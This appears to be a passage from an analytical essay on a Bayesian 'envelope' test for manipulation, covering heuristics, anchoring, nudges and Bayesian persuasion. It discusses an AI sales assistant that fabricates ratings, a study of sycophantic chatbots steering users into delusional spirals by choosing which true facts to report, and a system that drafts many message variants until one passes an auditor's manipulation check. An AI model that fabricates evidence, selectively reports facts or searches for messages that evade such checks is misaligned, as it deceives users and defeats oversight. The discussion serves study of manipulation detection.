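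If the envelope used the listener's own norms, the engineer could excuse himself whenever a householder sincerely believed that repetition was evidence. Objective norms avoid this problem, and they are easier to defend for some faults than for others. Noggle's doubts about them mainly concern relevance and emotion, where reasonable people often disagree. Werner observes that Noggle doesn't discuss treating some standards as objective and others as not. An envelope could do this by holding everyone to the same norm about copied reports while letting Jill's own considered view determine how much her job should matter to her holiday.

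### Better conditions instead of better reasoners

Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are a way to find out a person's considered view. They give her better information and more time to think but don't improve her reasoning, so she may still draw the wrong conclusion from that information.

This shortcoming is deliberate. Tarsney worries that a standard based on what people ought to believe would permit an AI system to deceive them for their own good. If the evidence shows that vaccines are generally safe, the system might hide facts about side effects to keep people from overreacting. That standard would also require developers or regulators to decide which beliefs are justified. Tarsney prefers conditions that evaluators can create, at least approximately, so that they can observe how people respond.

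For the water filter, evaluators could give shoppers the test reports, the reviews and the salesman's commission, let them think for a few days, and then ask what they would endorse as appropriate in a shopper's actual circumstances. A shopper who knows little about filters perhaps ought to find out more before buying, even though her fully informed self would not need to.

Testing people this way has a great advantage over testing imaginary listeners, because nobody has to specify how a good reasoner thinks. But it is slow. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single AI model would take at least thousands of hours of human work, which he considers unrealistic at scale.

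The procedure would not correct some faults in reasoning. A person who neglects base rates may neglect them just as badly after a week with the documents. If a pitch exploits that neglect, she may still endorse the belief it gave her. The pitch would then pass Tarsney's test, but the Bayesian comparison would flag it.

The procedure also requires judgments about what information is relevant and how much time is adequate. Ten minutes may be enough for a shopper to realise that the salesman was flattering her, but not for her to discover that five articles all reprint one report. The time allowed therefore acts partly like an envelope's width, because less time generally leaves more tricks undetected.

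Experiments of this kind could still help in writing a list of norms, by showing which ones people can follow. If most people stop treating copies as separate evidence once they have time to compare them, then a norm against double counting is realistic. But people can't meet an exact norm about the strength of evidence if they still overreact to weak evidence however long they think.

### Whether a list avoids choosing a width

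An envelope built from a list of norms needs a tolerance for each norm instead of a single width. If every norm were exact and the norms included the correct strength of each piece of evidence, only a Bayesian would satisfy them. Leaving a norm out is the same as giving it unlimited tolerance. Someone has to choose the tolerances between these extremes, and the numbers in the right-hand column are only illustrations.

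| Norm | Exact version | Tolerant version |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The probabilities of a claim and its opposite add up to 1 | They add up to between 0.95 and 1.05 |
| No predictable drift | Average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty | Movement is up to 20% greater |
| No double counting | A labelled copy has no effect | A copy has up to a tenth of the original's effect |
| Equivalent descriptions | The same probability after either wording | Probabilities within 5 points of each other |
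| Source reliability | An engineer's advice multiplies the odds by 3 | It multiplies them by 2 to 5 |

The tolerance for drift would admit an average forecaster from Augenblick and Rabin's data, whereas the exact version would not. But small tolerances can combine into a large one. Suppose a householder starts at 20% and the engineer's advice multiplies her odds by 5. If each of ten repetitions then has a tenth of that effect in log-odds, together they multiply her odds by another 5, and she ends at 86%. Each of her errors is within its limit, yet an engineer who repeated himself until someone reached 80% would now fall inside the envelope. If the envelope allowed repetitions no effect, she would stop at 56%, well below the 75% at which a new boiler is worth buying, and his visit would count as manipulation.

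A list of norms can therefore allow a very wide envelope even when each norm sounds strict. It also gives an evaluator who wants to clear a speaker five tolerances to adjust instead of one. The remedy is to publish the tolerances and calculate how far the most easily moved listener in the envelope could shift if she used all of them at once.

In return, a list of norms can be strict about one fault and lenient about another, which a simple limit on probability can't. The careful customer bought the filter because flattery took her from the correct 0.46 to 0.51. An envelope that admits anyone within 0.05 of the Bayesian wouldn't class that flattery as manipulation. A list can allow listeners in the envelope to misjudge the salesman's story about a satisfied customer but require them to give praise no weight. Some of them might then buy after the story alone, but the praise would change nobody's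 decision. If the test treats the praise as a separate message, it counts as manipulation, even though it raised her probability by only 0.05.

The strictest norms should probably be the ones that people can follow with little effort. It takes hardly any knowledge to ignore a labelled copy, or to recognise that praise for a shopper's judgment is no evidence about a filter. Judging an engineer's honesty takes experience that many householders don't have, so the norm about reliability should be looser.

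## Whether reasonable heuristics fall outside

People reason mostly by heuristics, even where an easy norm is available. They take a doctor's word, buy the brand they have heard of and leave the settings on a new phone as they find them. If a narrow envelope contains nobody who does these things, ordinary teaching, advice and testimony will count as manipulation whenever they work. Each such verdict would be a false alarm, meaning acceptable influence that the test flags. (A miss is the opposite error, manipulation that the test passes.)

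Like testimony, the recognition heuristic is one of Klenk's counterexamples to the view that manipulation bypasses reason. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two cities guesses, without consciously deliberating, that it is the larger. Klenk points out that relying on recognition is rational when recognition correlates with what the person wants to know.

This objection only partly applies to the envelope, which compares what listeners end up believing or doing, not how they got there. Suppose a pupil thinks there is a 20% chance that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Her teacher says that it is, and she becomes 98% sure without a second thought. If teachers say such things 99% of the time when they are true and 0.5% of the time when they are false, a Bayesian also reaches 98%, so the pupil belongs to even the narrowest envelope. So does a driver who brakes because a passenger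 shouts a warning, one of Klenk's examples of blameless influence. Speed isn't a sign of bad reasoning either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that rational models tend to be most successful for fast, automatic processes such as vision and motor control.

The objection is stronger when a shortcut and Bayes' rule lead to different beliefs. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether people who use such shortcuts are reasoning badly, and the number of false alarms depends on who is right.

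### Shortcuts that fit their surroundings

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defends heuristics by their results. His theory of ecological rationality holds that people make good use of simple rules that exploit the structure of their environment. These rules typically use a small part of the available information and need far less computation than calculating expected utilities. Lieder and Griffiths trace the theory to Herbert Simon's idea that it can be rational to take the first option that is good enough (*Resource-rational analysis*, 2020).

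In Bayesian terms, a heuristic suits its environment if it gives a cue about as much weight as the cue's likelihood ratio there warrants. Suppose a shopper has heard of only one of two brands of water filter, and the familiar brand is better in 70% of such pairs. A Bayesian who knew nothing else would choose the familiar brand with 70% confidence. The shopper can make the same choice without any calculation by picking the brand she recognizes.

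A shopper who goes by recognition alone can disagree with a Bayesian once she learns more, so an envelope could include her before she reads a test report and exclude her afterwards. A report that is four times as probable if the unfamiliar brand is better changes the odds from 7 to 3 in favor of the familiar brand to 7 to 12, and a Bayesian's confidence in the familiar brand falls to 0.37. The shopper still buys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a family of "non-compensatory" rules of this kind, in which one cue decides and the others can't outweigh it.

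Pothos and Pleskac (2022), in *Rethinking Rationality*, distinguish theories about whether people's judgments are consistent with some standard from theories about how well people achieve their goals. They also report a lack of evidence that the incoherence people show leaves them worse off. This supports Gigerenzer, but mainly for settings where nobody is trying to exploit the incoherence.

Gigerenzer defends heuristics but recognises that others can exploit people's reliance on them. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (Gigerenzer, 2015), he objects to governments that justify steering people by citing their irrationality. He thinks this justification blames only the individual mind and ignores institutions that steer people in order to take advantage of them. He also thinks it wrongly implies that educating people is hopeless, whereas his own research programme teaches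 them to use absolute risks and simple decision trees.

### The right amount of thought

A different defence starts from the effort that thinking takes. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. Under strict theory, she must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage thought that some departures from the theory were laudable as well as inevitable.

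A resource-rational person makes the best use of limited time, memory and computation. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) applies this idea to anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a number from a wheel of fortune and said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower. They then estimated the percentage. People who saw a high number gave higher estimates than people who saw a low one, although the number was irrelevant to the question.

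Lieder models an estimate as a series of small adjustments that starts from the number, or anchor. At each step the person considers a random change to her current estimate. She always accepts it if the new value is more probable given what she knows. If it is less probable, she accepts it with a probability equal to the new value's probability divided by the old one's. After enough steps the anchor no longer matters, but each step takes time. The best number of steps therefore minimises

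expected error + cost per step × number of steps

On average, each step removes about the same fraction of the remaining bias. If a fraction r remains after one step, then after t steps

average estimate ≈ rᵗ × anchor + (1 − rᵗ) × correct value

Suppose a boiler repair should cost £300, and the householder knows enough to work this out given enough thought. The engineer asks whether she expects to pay more or less than £700. Her estimate starts at £700, and each step of thinking halves the gap between it and £300. She values the time each step takes as much as £30 of error.

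| Steps | Average estimate | Error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £700 | £400 | £0 | £400 |
| 1 | £500 | £200 | £30 | £230 |
| 2 | £400 | £100 | £60 | £160 |
| 3 | £350 | £50 | £90 | £140 |
| 4 | £325 | £25 | £120 | £145 |

She should stop after three steps, at £350. An envelope centred on resource-rational reasoning would measure distance from £350 instead of £300. If the question left her at £600, she would still be far outside it.

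Lieder finds that the model can account for ten known features of anchoring. For example, time pressure, distraction and alcohol all reduce adjustment, and knowledge of the subject can reduce the bias. Lieder estimated two parameters separately for each experiment, which makes the fit less impressive. But a companion paper by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) also supports the hypothesis that people adapt how much they adjust and come close to the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. A related model in *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* likewise predicts a bias towards an outside anchor when a person stops sampling possible answers too soon.

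Other evidence counts against the account. According to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, anchors influence people told to ignore them, and even people who see them only subliminally. Some studies of the standard experiment found no sign of adjustment. If anchoring comes from saving mental effort, tired people should show more of it, and some experiments have found that they do. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess after waking at night doesn't magnify the bias.

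The model also does not fully explain why a rational person would start from a number she knows to be random, such as the one from the wheel of fortune, which is no evidence about the answer. Lieder suggests that the habit makes sense in ordinary conversation, where people usually ask relevant questions. If the engineer knows what repairs cost, his £700 is evidence, and a Bayesian would raise her estimate too.

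Pothos and Pleskac ask whether limits on computation should change what counts as rational. They observe that in medicine and law, people want the best possible decision, not merely an expedient one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between normative and prescriptive theories helps here. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct arithmetic, but reciting them would be a poor way to teach children. Similarly, £300 can be the right answer even if £350 is as close as anyone should expect a busy householder to get. An envelope needs the second figure because its purpose is to define whose reasoning is good enough.

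A serious weakness of a resource-rational centre is that the speaker can move it. If the engineer says that his offer ends in five minutes, the householder's time becomes more valuable. At £60 a step she should stop after two steps, at £400, so the envelope becomes more lenient just when he puts her under pressure. The remedy is to use the cost of thinking from before he created the hurry. By the same reasoning, listeners may be able to protect themselves easily by waiting briefly before they decide. *Pause before action* applies Lieder's model to a simple visual judgment and recommends a short wait as a resource-rational way to improve decisions.

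A speaker can also choose an extreme anchor. In Lieder's model, people settle on a number of adjustment steps that works well on average, so the bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the truth. Three steps from £1,500 leave the householder at £450. In experiments, the effect weakens once an anchor is already unrealistic, which limits this trick but doesn't remove it.

### What frames and nudges tell a listener

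Some apparent errors, possibly including framing effects, may be responses to evidence that the experimenter overlooked. Pothos and Pleskac note that people rate a gamble more highly when told the chance of winning than when told the chance of losing.

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie reply that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different evidence, because speakers don't choose their descriptions at random. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, so a listener can infer something about the glass's history from the phrase.

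A surgeon's choice between "90% survive" and "10% die" can work in the same way. Suppose surgeons use the first description 80% of the time when they think the operation suits the patient, 40% of the time when they have doubts, and the second description otherwise. The first then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of one-third. A patient who starts with a 0.50 probability that the operation suits her should move to 0.67 after hearing the first and 0.25 after hearing the second. If she accepts the operation in the first case and refuses it in the second, she has reasoned correctly, and a test that assumes the wording carries no information would raise a false alarm.

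Sher and McKenzie show that a frame can contain information, but that doesn't mean people respond to it for that reason, or by the right amount. Pothos and Pleskac describe a similar preference in capuchin monkeys, which inferences about a speaker's choice of words can hardly explain. The monkeys preferred an experimenter who showed them a little food and sometimes added more to one who showed them more and sometimes took some away, although both gave the same amount on average. The information in a frame can also disappear, as when a hospital instructs all its surgeons to say "90% survive" and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.

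The philosopher Neil Levy extends the defence to nudges in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). A nudge changes the setting of a choice without removing options or changing incentives, as when an employer enrols new staff at a higher rate of pension saving but lets them opt out. Levy denies that nudges bypass reasoning, which both their supporters and their critics tend to assume. He counts a mental process as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, even if it is unconscious. He argues that a default, a frame or a place at the top of a list usually works as an implicit recommendation, and that following recommendations is often rational.

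One of Levy's examples comes from an experiment with lung specialists. When they read a description of a patient, 54% ordered a scan, but when they read that another doctor had already ordered one, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy answers that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. He is right that it should count for something, but we can't tell from the percentages whether the specialists gave it the right weight.

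Levy's account is less convincing for ballots. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, even where officials draw the order by lot. Levy accepts that the order is then a bad reason, and says that a process which normally responds to good reasons has misfired. This may show that the voter was reasoning, but an envelope sets a standard for how well she must reason. If she knows that the order was drawn by lot, a Bayesian with her information would give it no weight.

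Levy also allows that bad defaults can undermine autonomy because, like lies, they give people bad reasons. Parmer (2023) argues in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* that many heuristics are good rules, and that a person can reason well while someone nudges her, particularly if she can drop the rule when she sees a better one. But because she reasons well, designers can rely on her to guide herself towards the designers' ends. An envelope that detects only poor reasoning would miss this kind of manipulation.

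*Nudges in a post-truth world* defines "nudges to reason" as nudges that make people more responsive to genuine evidence. For example, a viewer might dismiss a sound report with a likelihood ratio of 4 when it appears on a channel she dislikes, but raise her credence from 0.50 to 0.80 when a campaigner places it on a channel she trusts. If the choice of channel is no evidence of the report's accuracy, members of the envelope end at 0.80 in either case, so the placement doesn't count as manipulation.

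Geoff Keeling has argued that such nudges may still fail to respect autonomy. Levy (2017) replies in *Nudges to reason* that Keeling shows at most that some uses of them may threaten autonomy. The envelope can't settle this dispute, because it classifies the viewer's final belief as reasonable whether or not the campaigner treated her with respect.

### Six responses and three envelopes

These defences lead to different envelopes. Listeners in the strictest one respond only to a message's stated content, not to its phrasing or arrangement. In another, they also treat the speaker's choice of words, order and default as evidence. A third is centred on the belief a person would reach by making the best use of limited time and memory. The table applies each envelope to a common response.

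| Response | Only stated content counts | Choice of wording counts as evidence | Centred on resource-rational reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing a claim because most experts accept it | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Buying a filter because an advertisement made its name familiar | Outside | Inside if better brands advertise more | Inside if familiar brands are usually better and further checks would gain little |
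| Keeping the pension rate that an employer preselected | Outside | Inside if the employer probably chose it with staff in mind | Inside if comparing the rates would gain little |
| Accepting an operation after "90% survive" but not after "10% die" | Outside | Inside if the wording reflects the surgeon's judgment | The same, because converting one figure into the other is easy |
| Estimating £350 instead of £300 after hearing "more or less than £700?" | Outside | Inside if the speaker knows the usual price | Inside, even if the number is useless |
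| Becoming surer each time an engineer repeats his advice | Outside | Outside, unless he would repeat it less if the boiler were sound | Outside |

An appeal to expert consensus passes everywhere because the message states the consensus as a fact, and that fact is good evidence. The consensus deserves less weight if all the experts rely on one study, because their opinions are then not independent evidence.

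The content-only envelope would wrongly classify far too much influence as manipulation. Suppose a new employee thinks it equally likely that she should save 8% of her salary or 4%. Her employer would preselect 8% with probability 0.6 if that rate suits the staff and 0.3 if it doesn't. On seeing 8% preselected, a Bayesian would raise the probability that she should save 8% from 0.5 to 0.67. The content-only envelope would count the employer's sensible suggestion as manipulation. Some evidence suggests that defaults influence even people who know about them. This could be because defaults serve partly as advice, but inertia would also explain it.

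Counting wording as evidence removes most of these false alarms. To reach a verdict, an evaluator then has to find out what people in the speaker's position usually mean by their choices. Once she knows, the envelope no longer admits responses by default. For example, it would exclude an employee who became 95% sure that 8% was right just because the form had a box already ticked.

Resource limits excuse only some mistakes. A householder can easily remember that the same engineer gave her the same advice ten minutes ago, so she falls outside the third envelope if the repetition persuades her. Someone could reasonably fall inside it if they are persuaded by a claim they have heard many times over several months and have forgotten that it always came from one person.

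The second envelope, with the third's allowance for memory and hard calculations, is probably the best general choice. The strictest envelope excludes cues that a Bayesian would often use. A purely resource-rational envelope would permit a useless anchor, based on a psychological theory that the evidence only partly supports.

### An AI system that fabricates ratings

A heuristic can be sound in its usual setting and fail in one that someone has built to exploit it. Suppose a listener thinks a product has an even chance of being good. Products of this kind get high ratings 80% of the time if they are good and 20% if they are bad. The likelihood ratio is 4, so she is right to move from 0.50 to 0.80 when she sees high ratings.

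Now suppose an AI sales assistant fabricates the ratings and would have done so for any product. The ratings' real likelihood ratio is then 1, but the listener can't see this, so she moves to 0.80 as before and buys.

If the envelope's members know only what the listener knows, they also end at a credence of 0.80. Her excess over a Bayesian is then zero, and the message doesn't count as manipulation. If they know about the fabrication, they stay at 0.50, her excess is 0.30, and the message counts as manipulation. Her reasoning is the same in both cases, so the verdict of no manipulation is the better one. The system has deceived a good reasoner, as the engineer who recommends a new boiler to everyone does.

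The verdict changes if people learn that fabrication is common. Let f be the share of sellers who fabricate high ratings, whatever the product. The likelihood ratio becomes

(0.8 × (1 − f) + f) / (0.2 × (1 − f) + f)

| Share of sellers who fabricate | Likelihood ratio | Bayesian ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 2.1 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.50 |

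A listener who knows that half of sellers fabricate ratings but still moves to 0.80 is 0.20 above the Bayesian. Her heuristic is no longer reasonable, and the same false ratings can now count as manipulation. Fabricators also harm honest sellers, because even a sensible buyer will give their real ratings less weight.

How much she should check depends on the stakes. Suppose she gains £40 from a good filter and loses £60 on a bad one, so she should buy only if the probability that it is good is at least 0.60. If one seller in ten fabricates ratings, high ratings raise that probability to 0.75, and the chance that they are fake is about 18%. Learning that they were fake would return the probability to 0.50, and by not buying she would avoid an expected loss of £10. A perfect check is therefore worth about £1.80, which may not justify ten minutes of her time. For a heating system with gains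 and losses a hundred times as large, the check is worth about £180. Someone who trusts the ratings of a filter would therefore fall inside a resource-rational envelope, while someone who buys the heating system on the same evidence might fall outside it.

Some exploiters don't need to hide much. *Victimization mechanisms and countermeasures in telecom network fraud* describes fraudsters who promise annual returns of 30–50%. Victims anchor on the figure and may then disregard warning signs such as delays when they try to withdraw money. If an investor knows enough to expect 5%, a fraudster promises 40%, and each adjustment halves the gap, three steps would leave her expecting about 9%. With her savings at risk she should take more, and six would bring her to about 5.5%. If she goes on expecting 40%, she falls outside a resource-rational envelope even when its members know nothing about the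 fraud. A listener moved by the fabricated ratings stays inside that envelope because she had no comparable warning.

### Encouragement, humour and a good suit

Some harmless influence gives people no evidence. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 30% chance of finishing a marathon, and her confidence rises to 45% when a friend cheers her on. He would have cheered however badly she had trained, so the cheering has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the test seems to flag it.

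But encouragement can change the runner's actual chances. If cheering makes her try harder and raises her chance to 45%, a Bayesian who knows this will also estimate 45%. The evaluator must therefore ask the members about her chances after she has heard her friend. If the cheering convinces her that she has an 80% chance, the remaining 35 points are excess. Flagging that excess is a false alarm if her false confidence is harmless, but it seems right if she has a heart condition and her friend wants to win a bet. The envelope can't distinguish these cases because it depends on neither the friend's motive nor the harm.

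Humour raises fewer problems. A joke that only cheers someone up changes no belief or decision that the test measures. A teacher's joke may also get a class to listen to a sound argument it was ignoring. The pupils then reach the conclusion that good reasoners would have reached without the joke, as happens with a nudge to reason.

A joke in an advertisement is harder to classify, since it may make people buy a drink simply because they like the brand. If two drinks are equally good and cost the same, either choice is rational, so a member of the envelope could choose the advertised one. The joke therefore passes the nearly-best-actions standard, which also allows small losses, unless it makes people pay far more for the same drink.

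Klenk and Noggle don't regard dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, and the envelope test usually gives the same result. Suppose 95% of suitable candidates wear a suit to an interview, and so do 90% of unsuitable ones. The suit has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which should hardly affect the interviewer. Turning up without one has a ratio of 0.5. A candidate who dresses up mainly avoids sending a bad signal, and a good reasoner would respond to her almost as an ordinary interviewer would. If the interviewer hires her because the suit dazzles him, the test flags wearing it as manipulative.

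An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh biscuits is closer to manipulation. Klenk, following Anne Barnhill, counts this as manipulative even if the buyers know exactly what the agent is doing. The smell is not evidence about the roof or the price, and it will be gone when they move in. Under the envelope test, it is also manipulative if it makes them offer £5,000 more, but not if it only makes the viewing more pleasant, because then it hasn't changed anyone's decision.

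## Misleading influence that passes the test

A message that moves a perfect Bayesian passes the test at every envelope width, because every envelope includes her. The test therefore can't detect harmful influence that works on people who reason well. For example, a speaker can mislead a good reasoner by choosing what she gets to consider.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the law requires a prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation to a judge. He controls only the investigation's design: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows the design and knows he chose it to get convictions.

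As before, out of every 100 defendants, his best investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. That leaves the judge just sure enough to convict.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The prosecutor's choice | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| One that always finds the truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |

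The judge gets 70 verdicts right with the prosecutor's investigation, the same number she would have got right by acquitting everyone without one. The prosecutor can still gain because she would have acquitted the 40 defendants he clears anyway. He loses nothing by clearing them completely, and doing so makes his result against the other 60 more credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can generally benefit in this way when the receiver has a finite set of actions and the sender has some information he would want to share with her.

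The judge's posterior is exactly the Bayesian one, so her excess over the Bayesian is zero. A much stricter test would barely limit the prosecutor. Suppose a message passed only if it moved every member of an envelope that allows errors of 0.05. He would have to raise the Bayesian's probability of guilt to 0.55 so that the most sceptical member still convicted, and he would get about 55 convictions instead of 60.

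The prosecutor has less influence over a more cautious judge. Robertson finds that he still benefits when the judge is extremely loss-averse, meaning that she gives wrongful convictions especially heavy weight, as long as he doesn't underestimate her aversion. In the simple model, a judge who convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 0.9 would convict 33 defendants, about three of them innocent. If the prosecutor wrongly believed that 0.8 was enough, she would convict nobody. He also has to know roughly how many defendants are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of them. If the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, he can infer only that between 20% and 70% of defendants are guilty.

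Few speakers have to report everything they find, but Kamenica and Gentzkow list some who come close. US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers who want to publish a trial in a major journal must register it before enrolling anyone. Being free to lie or conceal evidence wouldn't help the prosecutor against this judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives a sender a larger gain, provided the receiver understands the sender's incentives.

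It is debatable whether he manipulates the judge. Her reasoning has no fault for him to exploit, so if manipulation requires exploiting one, his influence should pass the test. But half the people she convicts are innocent, so passing the test does not prove that influence is harmless.

### A chatbot that agrees with its user

Some people have become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, cite a project that has documented almost 300 such cases. A common explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to validate whatever its user says. They built a simulation to find out whether sycophancy could have this effect on a user who reasons perfectly. Each round has four steps:

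1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. If she is 70% sure that they are, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The bot privately draws two relevant facts. Each favours the true answer with probability 0.6 and the false answer with probability 0.4.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it chooses the reply that best supports the opinion she has just stated, and otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two at random.
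4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Every user started at 50% confidence, and every conversation lasted 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues raised π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and simulated 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% confident of the false answer. For comparison, they cite measured values of π between 0.5 and 0.7 for a range of frontier models.

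They compared two kinds of bot and two kinds of user. When it is being sycophantic, a fabricating bot may invent a fact, while a factual bot may only choose between the two true ones. A naive user assumes every reply is an honest random choice. An informed user knows how a sycophantic bot works but not how often this one is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate, π, as she goes along.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
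|---|---|---|
| Fabricating bot | Spirals become more common as π rises, and occur in half of conversations when π is 1 | Much rarer, but more common than with an impartial bot when π is between 0.1 and 0.5; they decline from 0.6 |
| Factual bot | Rarer than with fabrication, but more common than with an impartial bot even when π is 0.1 | Rarer than for naive users, but more common than with an impartial bot once π reaches 0.2 |

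Chandra and colleagues also tried a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Naive users spiralled less often with it than with the sycophantic bot, so fabrication alone doesn't account for the spirals. Informed users quickly noticed heavy sycophancy because the replies kept matching their opinions. They were worse at noticing that the factual bot was selecting its facts, and it misled them more often than the fabricating bot did.

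The most important result for the envelope is that a bot can make a naive user confident in a false answer just by selecting which true facts to report. In the simulation, each fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in the false answer once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. An impartial bot reports a misleading fact 40% of the time, so such a surplus is very unlikely. A factual bot that is always sycophantic reports one 64% of the time when she voices the false answer, because only one of its two facts has to favour that answer, and 16% of the time when she voices the true answer, because both facts have to be misleading.

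At a belief of 50%, these figures average out to the same 40%. But once she is about 71% sure of the false answer, most of what she hears supports it. Three misleading facts in a row at the start would take her to 77%. Under these settings, about 15% of such conversations would eventually bring her to 99%, though not always within 100 rounds, compared with less than 1% for an impartial bot. The bot never states a falsehood, and it only supports whatever she said last, so it isn't trying to convince her of anything.

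An informed Bayesian is much safer. If she understands her source, Bayes' rule implies that whenever she is 99% confident, she is right at least 99 times out of 100. Starting from 50%, her chance of ever becoming that confident of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. The informed users in the simulation don't know π, so this limit applies to their average rate of false confidence over all the values of π they consider possible, and the rate can be higher at some values. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a small increase matters when a billion people use a product.

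All of these conversations are simulated. Chandra and colleagues chose settings that seemed plausible, and report that other choices change the overall rates but not the pattern. The simulated user learns only from the bot, whereas a real person might also ask a doctor. The results show that delusion doesn't require bad reasoning, but not how many real cases involve good reasoning. In transcripts from two well-known cases, both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but kept spiralling, which could be a fault that an envelope would detect.

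The naive user in the simulation does not have this fault. Members of the envelope who share her assumption about the bot reach the same conclusion she does, so the conversation passes the test at every envelope width.

### Good reasons used as levers

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that a person can manipulate someone using only good reasons and sound arguments. The philosopher Claudia Mills had observed that manipulators judge a reason by whether it works, not by whether it is good, and concluded that they pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin accepts the observation but not the conclusion, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one.

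In one of Gorin's cases, a speaker plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months. To earn the listener's trust, he spends those months giving her sensible advice, sound arguments and facts she can easily check. He has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In another case, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions, but that issue won't win her the election. She adopts popular policies on everything else, argues for them persuasively and wins. Once in office, she pursues an environmental programme that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that her popular policies may have been the right ones.

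In the most disturbing case, Jacques has concluded after long reflection that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who will inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, and Jacques kills himself.

All three speakers pass the envelope test, because a good reasoner with the same information and values would respond as the listener did. They would probably fail Klenk's test, which requires the speaker to care about revealing reasons, not only about getting a result.

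A defender of the envelope can reply that the first speaker was preparing to deceive his listener but hadn't yet wronged her with his arguments. Everything she came to believe about the subjects they discussed was well supported, and her trust never led her into error. Green wronged her voters by hiding her main aim, and a rule against concealment could condemn that without treating her good arguments as manipulation. These replies require giving up the intuition that both people were manipulating all along. Gorin finds that intuition plausible, but others may not.

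The James case is harder to explain away because his arguments would be just as strong if Jacques knew about the inheritance. Gorin considers the reply that James exploits Jacques's mistaken belief that a life without God isn't worth living, and so keeps him from acting on the reasons he really has. Evaluators could build this reply into an envelope by including only listeners with reasonable values, but they would then have to decide which values are reasonable. The restriction would still miss the Green case, because her voters may have had excellent reasons to support her policies.

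### The obliging member

The test flags a message only if it moves no member of the envelope, so a message that moves even one member passes. This matters little for a salesman with a single pitch, but a system that can try thousands of messages may find one that passes.

Suppose an auditor builds an envelope from 200 listener models, each with its own small quirks. A worthless pitch has a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering any given model's quirk, independently of the others, so it has about a 2% chance of triggering at least one and passing. A system that drafts 10,000 variants can expect about 200 to pass, and it can send whichever of those works best on the customer. Adding models makes the problem worse, and with 20,000 of them about 86% of the variants would pass. Training that rewards sales and penalises flagged messages favours whatever gets through, even if nobody designs the system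 to cheat.

A distance envelope already contains every listener within its limit, so there is nothing to search for. But a speaker can exploit it by adding a little real evidence to a trick. For the water-filter shopper, with an envelope width of 0.05, a true fact with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 is enough to make the most movable member buy, and the accompanying flattery can then be of any strength and still pass the test. Measuring excess movement solves this problem.

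### Majorities, informed members and a rule on selection

Requiring a pitch to move more than half of the 200 listener models would stop it from passing through a chance match with one of them. But if the members' errors in a distance envelope are spread evenly on both sides of the Bayesian answer, more than half of them buy only when the Bayesian would also buy, so the envelope's width no longer matters. With the same spread of errors, a smaller quota amounts to choosing a narrower envelope. Requiring 10% of members to move, for example, reduces the effective width by a fifth. Neither rule changes the result for the prosecutor or the naive user's chatbot, because both move the Bayesian herself.

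Another repair is to tell the members how the speaker really chooses his messages. This exposes fabricated ratings and also works against selected truths. Suppose the water-filter salesman has five independent laboratory tests. A favourable result is twice as likely if the filter removes lead, and an unfavourable one is twice as likely if it doesn't. Two of the five are favourable, and he shows the shopper only those. He would do the same whenever he had at least two favourable results.

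| What the listener knows | Ends at | Buys at 0.50? |
|---|---|---|
| Two favourable results, which she takes to be all there are | 0.63 | Yes |
| Two favourable results that he picked from five | 0.43 | No |
| All five results | 0.18 | No |

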